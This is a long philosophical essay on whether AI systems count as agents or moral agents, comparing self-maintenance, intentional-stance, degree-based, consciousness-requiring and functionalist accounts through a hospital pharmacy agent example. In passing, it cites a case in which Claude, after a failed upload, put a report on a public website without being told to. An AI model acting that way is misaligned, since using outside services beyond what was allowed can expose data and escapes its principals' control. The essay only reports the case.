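Barandiaran and colleagues call such a self-sustaining network "autonomous". A bacterium can be autonomous in this sense, although it can't examine its values, as personal autonomy requires. This sense also requires more than machine autonomy, since a system can run without human input and do nothing to maintain itself. A thermostat, for example, doesn't qualify, because the householder chooses the temperature and the thermostat's continued existence doesn't depend on the room reaching it. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly deny that a system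 is a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function that it optimises.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people and equipment maintain it, and because it isn't clear whether "the system" is the model, the text passing through it or the hardware. They also argue that it fails the normativity condition because its goals come from its training and it doesn't risk falling apart if it performs badly. In their view, it partly meets the asymmetry condition, especially when developers add memory, planning and tools, because its earlier outputs then help shape what it does next. The pharmacy agent is in much the same position. A shortage of antibiotics would be bad for the patients and the hospital, but not for the software.

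Longin disagrees, and argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Their programs distinguish them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and they have goals such as reducing error. But he also says that an agent's norms must come from the agent itself, and programmers supplied the goals he counts as norms. His argument works only if one drops this requirement, which is what made the condition demanding.

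The self-maintenance account also allows for people acting for things they care about more than survival, as they often do. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that also sustains itself, so someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has norms that come from being one. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Being alive is therefore enough for agency but may not be necessary. Artificial agents may then be possible, though of a kind nobody has yet built.

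### Four cases compared

| | Causal account | Intentional stance | Self-maintenance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | No, because it has no beliefs or desires | Yes, minimally, because it reliably avoids harmful substances | Yes |
| Dog | Only if dogs have beliefs and desires | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Borderline | No, because someone else sets its norm |
| Pharmacy agent | Only if its internal states count as beliefs and desires | Yes | No |

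The accounts disagree most about the bacterium and the pharmacy agent. The bacterium has a stake in what it does but can barely represent anything. The pharmacy agent can represent stock, suppliers and future demand, but its own survival doesn't depend on what happens to the wards. People usually have both features, which may be why ordinary talk about agency doesn't separate them.

The pharmacy agent's setting doesn't change any of these verdicts. Under setting 3, the software has more influence on its surroundings and so comes closer to interactional asymmetry, but it still fails the other two conditions of the self-maintenance account. On the causal account, a stock record doesn't become a belief just because the pharmacist has stopped checking the orders.

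### Whether origin matters

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma defines agents as intentional beings that perform acts. Dogs are agents in this sense, but not rational agents, because they can't deliberate about reasons. Trees are not agents, since growing leaves is not an act. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably disagree about trees, because they hold that being alive is enough for agency.

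Himma classes an agent as natural if it is a product of biology and artificial if it is manufactured. Manufacturers must work with materials external to themselves, which presumably prevents children from counting as artefacts of their parents. Whether something is an agent at all is a separate question. A sophisticated computer is clearly artificial, but it would also have to meet the criteria for agency to be an artificial agent. Himma's further conditions for moral agency concern free choice and the understanding of right and wrong.

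Dung argues that a good account of agency should be neutral about origin. Otherwise, we might have to deny that a machine was an agent even if it behaved and functioned exactly like a human. Dung accepts that research might show that agency depends on biology, but thinks a definition shouldn't decide this in advance. The self-maintenance account is also neutral about origin, since a protocell made in a laboratory could meet its conditions.

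Origin could still matter indirectly, because it affects where a system's goals come from. A hospital and its programmers chose the pharmacy agent's goal, and natural selection shaped the bacterium's, so neither system chose its own. On the self-maintenance account, the goal belongs to the bacterium because of what happens to the bacterium now if it fails. If a pharmacy agent had to earn the money for its servers, repaired its own software, and changed its behaviour to stay in operation, it would come much closer to being an agent on this account, even though people had built it.

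A related objection is that programmers make all of a machine's decisions. Misselhorn grants that software determines what a chess program does, even when nobody can predict its moves. But she argues that people would still be agents even if the laws of nature determined everything they did, so being determined can't be enough to disqualify a machine from agency.

### Do AI systems have even basic agency?

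Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They don't think basic agency requires consciousness. Their main example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", are reactive, cannot learn from experience as it happens, and have no body engaged with the world.

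The premise about objectives doesn't fit the AI agents that people use in 2026. Training gives a language model a fixed objective, such as predicting the next word, but a user can later give it almost any task in ordinary language. The agent's method isn't fixed either. In Anthropic's case of the failed upload, no one had programmed Claude to try a public website instead.

Formosa and his co-authors could reply that training shaped the dispositions behind this behaviour. It did, but evolution shaped the bacterium's dispositions too. If the bacterium can be an agent with inherited dispositions, we can't conclude that software isn't one because its dispositions were trained, at least without some further argument.

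The claim about learning is partly right, because using a language model doesn't normally change its parameters, the numbers set during training. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But developers can let an agent keep notes, and an agent can read the error message from one attempt before making another. These forms of adaptation are limited, but so is a bacterium's, and a standard strict enough to rule out the software as an agent might also rule out the bacterium.

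Some AI systems can also act without a prompt, so calling them all reactive is misleading. A chatbot responds to prompts, but the pharmacy agent can start preparing an order when stock runs low. Someone had to install it and connect it to the stock records, but no one has to start each task.

The part of the argument that survives concerns where an AI agent's goals come from and what they mean to the system. Users and developers supply the goals, and the agent doesn't need to achieve them to continue existing. Even an extremely flexible agent could have no stake in its goals in this sense. Having such a stake is the normativity condition of the self-maintenance account, so the argument will persuade mainly people who already accept that account.

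Formosa and colleagues also appeal to Dennett, and hold that from his stance AI's goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". On Dung's reading of Dennett, this contrast makes little sense, because if ascribing goals to the software reliably helps people predict its behaviour, the software has those goals in the only sense the stance requires.

They have a stronger case that AI systems lack personal autonomy. On their account, a fully autonomous agent sets its own goals, has a reasonable range of worthwhile options, and can reflect on and revise its values. They illustrate the second requirement with Joseph Raz's example of a man in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" through training and they can't critically revise them.

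The failed upload is no evidence against this, because Claude's search for another way to make the report available doesn't show that it questioned whether doing so was worthwhile. A language model can produce criticism of a goal when asked, but Formosa and colleagues would reply that such words aren't enough, just as a model that produces the sentence "I respect myself" doesn't thereby have self-respect. Their argument about personal autonomy therefore needs the premise that producing reflective language is different from reflecting, rather than the premise that AI behaviour is rigid. That difference is much harder to test than rigidity.

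### Agency in degrees

Longin argues that asking only whether something is an agent is too crude for artificial systems. The causal account excludes all of them and, on his reading, the self-maintenance account includes all of them. Neither account distinguishes diagnostic software from an advanced humanoid robot.

He proposes a scale with these two accounts at its ends and other kinds of agency between them. One intermediate kind draws on the "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others believe. Such a system could work out the goal of a movement, register where an object is, and expect others to act on where they last registered it. For example, it would expect a nurse to look for the saline on the shelf where she left it, even if someone had since moved it. In 2020, Longin thought that common AI systems didn't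 meet this standard but that some future designs might. However, this is an odd test of agency, because a solitary animal could presumably pursue its goals without understanding anyone else's.

Misselhorn's scale has two dimensions, intelligence and autonomy, and applies to animals, people, groups and some machines. She uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, but her definition doesn't make clear whether it means how much a system is allowed to do without intervention or how much it could do. On the first reading, the pharmacy agent seems to rank higher under setting 3 than under setting 1, because no one intervenes in its orders. On the second, the change of setting makes no difference to its rank.

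Dung's account is more detailed, with five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** at a minimum, the system keeps seeking or maintaining certain states. At a high level, it represents possible outcomes and their value, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A system that has merely learned which actions tend to pay off falls short of this.
- **Autonomy:** at a minimum, the system starts its own activity. At a high level, it also relies more on learning than on knowledge that its designer built in. Cats score highly because they learn flexibly and acquire new preferences.
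- **Efficacy:** the system affects the world without needing someone else to act for it.
- **Planning:** the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time. It must have learned that some outcomes are useful as steps towards others.
- **Intentionality:** the system acts for reasons. Dung's proposal is that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, is enough for this.

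Dung doesn't include consciousness in any of his dimensions of agency, though he accepts that it might be necessary for some of them. He also leaves aside acting for moral reasons, which is a special form of agency.

A system can score high on some dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, may score high on every dimension except efficacy. A chess program has goals, but it may never act for reasons in Dung's sense. It would often be pointless to ask which of two such systems is "more" of an agent.

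Agency can come in degrees and still have a threshold. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that traditional thresholds are too high because they are modelled on human beings, and so exclude most animals as well as machines. But it still draws a distinction in kind between having agency and merely displaying some agent-like qualities. Dung also keeps a threshold, though a low one, which requires a system to have at least some goal-directedness.

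### What a change of setting moves

Dung's dimensions show exactly what the pharmacy agent gains when the hospital moves it from setting 1 to setting 3. Some scores depend on software details, but these details are the same under both settings.

| Dimension | Setting 1 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal, and high if it compares the expected value of possible orders | The same |
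| Autonomy | At least minimal, because it prepares orders without a prompt, and high if it also learns flexibly from past demand | The same |
| Efficacy | None, because the pharmacist has to act on its proposals | Higher, because it places the orders itself |
| Planning | Some, if it has learned to buy early to avoid later shortages | The same |
| Intentionality | Presumably none, because it can't reflect on its reasons | The same |

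Only efficacy changes. Dung measures it by how much a person has to be involved. A system that only gives information to someone who then acts on it has no efficacy. If the system acts while a person supervises and corrects it, as in setting 2, its efficacy is low. High efficacy requires the system to act directly on the physical world without help or monitoring. Setting 3 removes the pharmacist, but people still have to pack and deliver the drugs, so the agent's efficacy is probably between low and high.

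The autonomy score, by contrast, stays the same. Dung's "autonomy" concerns whether a system starts its own activity and learns, and the pharmacy agent does both equally under settings 1 and 3. If the hospital had required the pharmacist to request each proposal, removing that requirement would have changed the autonomy score too.

According to Dung, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the pharmacy agent has more agency under setting 3 than under setting 1. Its code and data are the same in both settings, but efficacy depends partly on what other people allow or prevent. Similarly, a prisoner gains agency when a guard unties her hands, even though her beliefs, plans and reasons for acting haven't changed.

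## The standard view, on which moral agency requires a mind

On the standard view, moral agency depends on the mind behind the behaviour, so giving a system more autonomy does not in itself make it a moral agent. A prisoner can do more once a guard unties her hands, but she is no more a moral agent than before, because she could already tell right from wrong and choose whether to lie. People who hold this view deny that software has the right kind of mind, however much people let it do on its own.

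### Johnson's conditions

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) holds that we can judge behaviour morally only if it meets five conditions, which she takes from the theory of action. The table applies them to a pharmacist who orders the wrong batch because she can't be bothered to check, and to the pharmacy agent under setting 3.

| Condition | The pharmacist | The pharmacy agent |
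|---|---|---|
| An internal state of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act", which together form a reason | She wants to finish early, believes the batch will probably do, and intends to order it | Not met |
| An outward, physical event | She presses a button | It sends an order |
| The internal state causes the event | Her reason leads her to press it | The state of its program produces the order |
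| The event has an outward effect | The wrong batch arrives | The same |
| The effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it | A patient's treatment is late | The same |

Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. Their internal states cause what they do, and what they do can hurt people, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. But she argues that they fail the first condition for two reasons. Their internal states aren't mental states, and even if we called them mental, none would be an intending to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom.

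Davidson explained action by a belief and a desire. Johnson adds an intending to act, because two people can share their beliefs and desires and still behave differently. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John formed an intending to act. Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom. She admits that this freedom makes human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality and accountability would make no sense without it.

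Some computer programs are also unpredictable, and some learn to behave in ways that their programmers don't understand. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This reply is too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own, because if we can't tell whether the two are alike, we can't rule out that they are. Her claim that computers lack mental states would be enough by itself, but she gives less argument for it, mainly objecting that people who ascribe mental states to computers are stretching the word "mental".

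Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral, however. A landmine that kills a child years after a war has no mind, but it differs from a falling rock because someone designed it to explode under pressure and someone else put it in that field. Their intentions explain why it was there and what it did. She says the same of a program that learns the best way to break into other people's computers, since it learns in the way its designer programmed. She calls such things "moral entities", which take part in human action without being agents by themselves. She therefore rejects descriptions of a machine that leave out its makers and users, including some that Floridi and Sanders would allow.

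### Himma's conditions

Himma starts from accountability. According to *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, a moral agent is something that moral standards apply to and that is answerable for its behaviour under them. This takes two capacities. One is the capacity to choose freely, which requires at least that the agent itself directly causes what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does in his rage. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into four abilities:

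- understanding moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
- seeing which facts make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head;
- applying principles correctly in paradigm cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

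A pharmacist deliberating about which ward ought to get a scarce drug would use all four. Consciousness is not one of the four, but Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that they all presuppose it. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame, so it would be silly to reprimand the pharmacy agent, however sophisticated its calculations.

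This argument connects consciousness to praise and blame more directly than to the abilities on the list. An agent may not need to be capable of shame to see why a loaded gun is relevant. One could agree with Himma about reprimands and still think that an unfeeling agent could do wrong, and that people would have to respond to it in some other way.

### Three roles for artefacts

Johnson returned to the subject in a 2014 chapter with Merel Noorman, which Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* describes and criticises. Johnson and Noorman distinguish three things people may mean when they call an artefact an agent.

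People who call an artificial system an agent may mean that it contributes causally to an outcome, together with the people who built it and use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering results. People may also mean that the system acts on someone's behalf, the role that Johnson and Powers describe in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*. For example, a trading platform now does what a stockbroker used to do for a client, within limits that people set but without anyone specifying each step. Or they may mean that the system is an autonomous agent, which chooses freely how to act.

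Johnson and Noorman accept that artefacts can fill the first two roles but not the third. They also deny that doing the same job as a person gives an artefact the same moral standing. A traffic light and a traffic officer both direct cars, but only the officer can be at fault for sending one into a crowd.

The pharmacy agent contributes causally under setting 1, when its proposal leads the pharmacist to place an order. Under setting 3, it acts on the hospital's behalf. The third role requires autonomy in the moral sense, the capacity to choose freely, which Johnson and Noorman warn against confusing with autonomy in the engineering sense. They argue that without this capacity, rules about how a being ought to behave would make no sense. Confusing the two senses can make the change from setting 1 to setting 3 look like progress towards the third role, especially if the hospital now calls the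 software "autonomous".

Tollon accepts the first two roles but has two complaints about the third. One is that even the engineering sense of "autonomy" misdescribes how people develop these systems. Developers repeatedly repair and restart a system when it runs into errors, rather than preparing it once and leaving it to run. Its intelligence is therefore partly their work. This is true, but it barely weakens Johnson and Noorman's distinction, because a robotic vacuum cleaner that has been repaired still cleans the house without supervision.

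His other, more serious complaint is that Johnson bases moral autonomy on a freedom that is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Many philosophers think that people could act freely even if determinism were true. If they are right, Johnson can't exclude machines on this ground, much as Misselhorn argued about the chess program. Tollon points to accounts that avoid the problem by defining autonomy as, for example, governing oneself or acting free of coercion and manipulation.

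Defenders of the standard view can adopt one of these accounts without giving up much. A being's ability to examine and revise its values, or to recognise reasons and act on them, doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. The pharmacy agent can't examine its values, and it doesn't recognise anything as a moral reason. Tollon's criticism therefore weakens Johnson's case that no machine could ever be a moral agent, but it doesn't support the idea that the pharmacy agent is one.

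Tollon also argues that autonomy doesn't imply responsibility. He imagines a military drone that flies by itself to a location a person programmed, and hits civilians because that person made a mistake. The drone is autonomous but not responsible. Johnson and Noorman would presumably agree, since the drone has autonomy only in the engineering sense.

### Reflexive autonomy and the duties of institutions

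Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, defends a version of the standard view based on reasoning rather than a special kind of freedom. On her account, moral agents can deliberate, understand and reflect on their actions and the likely outcomes, evaluate their reasons, and act accordingly, so we can expect them to know what morality requires and blame them when they ignore it. She argues that machines, including ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry, currently lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires.

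Erskine thinks that formal organisations, including states, can be moral agents with duties of their own. A hospital, for instance, can review how it stores drugs, decide that its reasons for storing them that way were bad, and change its procedures. It therefore makes sense to say that the hospital itself had a duty to store them safely. She criticises theorists of international relations who argue that states are agents because they resemble people in every respect, including consciousness.

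Institutions are a problem for Himma's argument, because a hospital doesn't feel shame. He could reply that its managers do. But a pharmacy agent contains no managers, so the example of institutions can't settle whether something with no conscious parts could be a moral agent.

### The case against requiring consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a robot could be a moral agent without being phenomenally conscious. She asks us to imagine that philosophers and computer scientists are building a robot to be a moral agent, and can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in its mental states. For example, it hurts a person to touch a hot stove. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness, which means only that information is available for uses such as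 memory and reasoning. A "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that works just like a human but experiences nothing, would have only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand off the stove without feeling pain.

Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that the four main capacities required for moral agency are all possible without phenomenal consciousness.

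#### Action

Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without feeling anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel any longing for it. Semler adds that the most popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal relationships, and none of these has to involve feeling. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but she objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

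These examples all involve people who are conscious in other ways. A defender of the consciousness requirement could say that the traveller's belief is a belief only because she could consciously consider it, which a robot that stored the same fact could never do. But this argument requires a theory of belief that gives conscious thought a special place, and the theories Semler lists don't.

#### Moral concepts

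Toddlers can act but aren't moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, though she suggests this may be hard. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler argues that a being could meet this standard for the concept of pain without ever having felt pain. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

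Semler considers an objection from the philosopher Rodogno, who compares wrongness to the colour red. Suppose a blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can work out a great deal about colours, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp how they affect people's moods, because those effects depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, he argues, nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. Semler replies that it is implausible that the woman has no concept of red. The woman can learn that blue makes people calm, and even why it does.

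The woman learns about colours from people who can see, however, so she may be borrowing a concept that depends on their experience. An unfeeling robot might borrow the concept of wrongness from people in the same way. Anyone defending the consciousness requirement on this basis would have to explain why a borrowed concept isn't good enough. A robot that could reliably tell which acts were wrong would seem to know what its obligations were, wherever it got the concept.

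#### Responsiveness to moral reasons

Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that someone would be hurt, count this against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. Semler argues that a being that feels nothing could do all of this. It could learn from a description that someone was in pain, or work it out from knowing what pain does to the brain.

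The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that moral agents must also "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people usually make moral decisions this way, but that it isn't the only way. People sometimes follow their reasoning when they feel no pull, or when their feelings pull the other way. Feelings can also make people behave worse, which is why Arkin suggested that weapons without fear or frustration might behave more ethically than soldiers.

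Véliz also argues that a being without experiences couldn't care about anyone, and so couldn't act for moral reasons. Semler answers that most philosophers reject the idea that people do everything for the sake of their own pleasure. If moral motives needn't aim at good feelings, she argues, an unfeeling being could desire that others do well. This answer seems inadequate, because a nurse may care about a patient entirely for the patient's sake and yet be able to care only because she has feelings. The claim that people aren't always selfish is about what moral motives aim at, and it is compatible with Véliz's view that only a feeling being can have them.

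#### Moral understanding

A person could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it. Semler takes her account of understanding from Alison Hills, who describes it as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feelings.

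Some philosophers think that moral understanding requires sharing other people's feelings, and point to psychopaths, who are good at recognizing what others feel but don't share it. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may lack moral agency because they have trouble governing themselves rationally. She adds that people understand many wrongs they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, and people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although nobody knows what its suffering is like.

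Véliz has a good reply to Semler's examples. She thinks that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, as everyone in the examples does. Semler concedes that her own claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of pain would help someone understand the rest of morality.

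Hills's standard suggests an answer to the first question. It requires a grasp of what makes an act wrong, and much of what makes it wrong to burn someone is how a burn feels. A being that had never felt anything could know only from others' reports that burns hurt, which is a reason to doubt that it could fully understand cruelty. But this does little to answer Semler's second question, because breaking a promise or dividing money unfairly can be wrong even if it causes no pain. An unfeeling being might therefore understand some parts of morality much better than others.

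### What remains of the requirement

A critic might say that Semler describes something that only resembles a moral agent. Brey (2014), for example, expects that some future robots may be able to deliberate about morality but will probably still lack important features of human agents. Semler asks such critics to name the missing feature. If they answer that only conscious actions count, they may have to excuse many human actions. A pharmacist who orders the wrong drug out of habit, while thinking about her holiday, may not be conscious of what she is doing, but most people would still blame her.

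Semler claims to have shifted the burden of proof, not to have refuted the requirement. She accepts that she won't persuade philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, a view close to Himma's argument about pride and shame. She agrees that praising an unfeeling agent to make it happy would be pointless, but thinks the agent could still deserve the praise. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen makes the related argument that a being could be autonomous without being a welfare subject, something whose life can go well or badly for it.

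Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives another argument against the requirement, which is that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people are good at judging who is a moral agent but don't know whether others are conscious. One obvious reply is that we do seem to know that other people are conscious. Another is that a condition can be real even if we can't check it. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. This answers the first reply better than the second. It also gives up much of the argument's original appeal, because people have far less practice in judging whether non-humans are moral agents.

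### A functionalist who keeps the demanding conditions

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) takes a functionalist approach to moral agency. She imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people but whose body works in ways that scientists can't yet explain. People might have conflicting intuitions about whether TJ is a moral agent. Semler proposes to settle such cases by working out which capacities moral agency requires and then finding out whether the entity has them. She also asks whether our answer should change if TJ's brain were made of gummy worms.

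Her functionalism is far more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's, because she drops only consciousness from the standard view's requirements and keeps mental states and moral understanding. She also distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also be responsible for those actions. On this account, a machine might one day do wrong without being a suitable target for blame.

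Semler concludes that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones are not. She argues that existing systems have no mental states, even on theories that ascribe beliefs by interpreting behaviour, and so can't act intentionally. She also finds that they have only minimal moral competence. These findings concern language models and reinforcement learning systems as of January 2025, when she finished the thesis. The finding about competence might not hold for better systems, but her argument about consciousness doesn't depend on their capabilities.

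Gudmunsen also thinks that artificial moral agents are possible but don't exist yet. On this account, a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous in a demanding sense. A machine might give excellent moral answers by deferring to someone else's moral judgment, but then it wouldn't be responsible for acting on them. Gudmunsen adds that designed systems generally lack the necessary autonomy because of how they came about.

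Semler argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to current AI systems, even if their outputs are accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Most drug orders are too routine for this to matter much. But if an antibiotic runs short, someone has to decide which ward will go without. A pharmacist can make that decision for moral reasons under setting 1, whereas under setting 3 the software might send the drug to the same ward, but not for any moral reason.

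### The verdict on the pharmacy agent

Johnson, Himma, Erskine and Semler disagree about freedom and consciousness, but by all their standards the pharmacy agent is not a moral agent under any setting. It has records, forecasts and a stock target, but it has no concept of wrongness and can't reflect on whether its target is good. If its programmers told it to prioritise urgent orders, it would do so without recognising that a patient's need was a reason to hurry.

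The setting does not change any of the capacities that the standard view requires for moral agency. Under setting 3, the software can cause a late treatment without anyone else's approval, but the standard view denies that it is a moral agent because it lacks a mind, whether or not it can cause harm.

Erskine distinguishes being a moral agent from being free to act in a particular case. We need to know both before we can blame someone for an act or omission. Suppose a fault locks the pharmacist out of the ordering system for a day. Nobody could fairly blame her for the orders she couldn't place, but she would still be a moral agent. When the fault is fixed, she regains her freedom to place orders. The software gains a similar freedom under setting 3, but it lacks the capacities that made the pharmacist a moral agent even while she was locked out.

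## The functionalist view, on which behaviour is enough

On the functionalist view, whether something is a moral agent depends only on its observable behaviour and organisation. The understanding and power to choose that make the locked-out pharmacist a moral agent on the standard view don't matter. Floridi and Sanders (2004) give the best-known version in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They call their subject "mind-less morality" and conclude that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

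### Levels of abstraction

The argument starts from the way people describe things at different levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, each of which is a variable with a defined range of values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later restatement of the theory, Floridi imagines three people discussing what is probably a car. One mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, another its replacement engine and worn leather, and the third its market value and the price of spare parts. Each describes the same object at a different level, and none of them is mistaken.

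The choice of level affects which changes seem to come from inside a thing. If an observer records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself. Floridi calls this an internal transition, a change of state without input from the environment. Once the observer also records the accelerator's position, the same change counts as an external transition, because it follows from an input.

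Floridi denies that this makes every description equally good. We can rank levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. He adds that most things, such as a magnetic strip that holds a kitchen knife, are not agents at any level.

### From agent to moral agent

An earthquake and a person both count as agents at a level of abstraction that includes only whether something affects its surroundings. Floridi and Sanders add three criteria to include people but exclude earthquakes.

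| Criterion | What it requires | The pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | The system and its environment act on each other | It reads the stock records, and its proposals or orders affect the stock |
| Autonomy | The system can change its state without direct outside influence | It revises its forecasts overnight, when nobody has sent it anything new |
| Adaptability | The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state | After several winter shortages, it starts to reorder antibiotics earlier |

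A hospital thermostat that reads the temperature and the patients' condition meets only the first criterion, because it just responds to its readings by a fixed rule. A pharmacy agent with fixed rules would fail the third criterion, so we will assume from here on that the software learns from past demand.

"Autonomy" has another sense here. It is close to machine autonomy, but it concerns particular changes of state and depends on what the observer records. It has little to do with latitude, since the pharmacy agent revises its forecasts overnight under setting 1 even though it is not allowed to place any orders.

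Adaptability depends on the level too. Floridi's example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Menace has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in a box stand for the possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. After a loss, he removes the beads that Menace played. After a draw he doubles them, and after a win he quadruples them, so Menace eventually stops losing.

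Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it is not adaptive. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, and at that level it meets all three criteria. But someone who can also see inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows the same rules for beads. At that level its learning looks like an ordinary change of state, and it is not an agent. Floridi thinks learning software in general is also adaptive at a level that hides its code but not at one that reveals it.

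Floridi counts any agent as a moral agent if it is capable of "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. He asks us to imagine watching two entities, H and W, through a security camera in a hospital. Both respond to a patient's condition, make flexible decisions, and change their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but we can't tell which from what we observe. Floridi argues that we should therefore count both as moral agents.

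The example is less neutral than it looks because the camera doesn't record anything that defenders of the standard view care about, such as Johnson's "intending to act". So H and W unsurprisingly look alike. Floridi therefore has to show that what the camera leaves out is irrelevant to moral agency, which he tries to do by answering objections.

One objection is that artificial agents have no goals. He replies that we could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and both H and W would still pass. Another is that they have no intentions. He answers that nobody has guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, and that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could count people as moral agents even if they had no inner life. As with Gudmunsen's argument, our inability to check a condition doesn't show that it isn't required, and the appeal to consequentialism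 will persuade mainly people who already accept it.

His reply about freedom is weaker. He argues that artificial agents are free in the relevant sense because they are not deterministic, and so could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But he also says that a level usually omits whatever would make a system's changes deterministic. By that standard, a car would count as free at any level that omitted its accelerator.

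### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders also define when an agent is morally good or evil. Suppose the observables at the chosen level are o₁, …, oₙ. A threshold function f turns their values into a single value, and people agree in advance on a tolerance T. The agent is good if, at all times,

f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ T

and evil if some action takes f above T. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. For the hospital thermostat, it could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and their desired well-being.

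For the pharmacy agent, suppose f is the share of a month's orders that are wrong and the hospital sets T at 0.4%. In a month with 400 orders, the agent is good if one order is wrong (0.25%) and evil if two are (0.5%). The hospital could instead define f as the longest delay to any patient's treatment and set T at four hours. The agent would then be evil in a month with one wrong order and a six-hour delay.

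People make most of the moral judgements before anyone applies the formula. They decide what to measure and, as Floridi acknowledges, use their ethical judgement to set the tolerance. "Evil" then means little more than "below the agreed standard". Floridi applies the definition to a computer game built on something like Menace. By this definition, the program behaves unethically if it still loses after enough practice, because players would win too easily and the game might fail in the market.

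### Accountability without blame

The objection Floridi takes most seriously is that nothing can be a moral agent unless it can be responsible for what it does. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame software. He answers by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if the agent is its source. To be responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states, and only then can it deserve praise or blame. This is an unusual use of "accountable", which normally means having to answer to someone.

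One of Floridi's examples is search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the dog thinks of the search as a game and isn't morally responsible for the result. Another example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. Floridi calls him accountable for these evils but not responsible for them.

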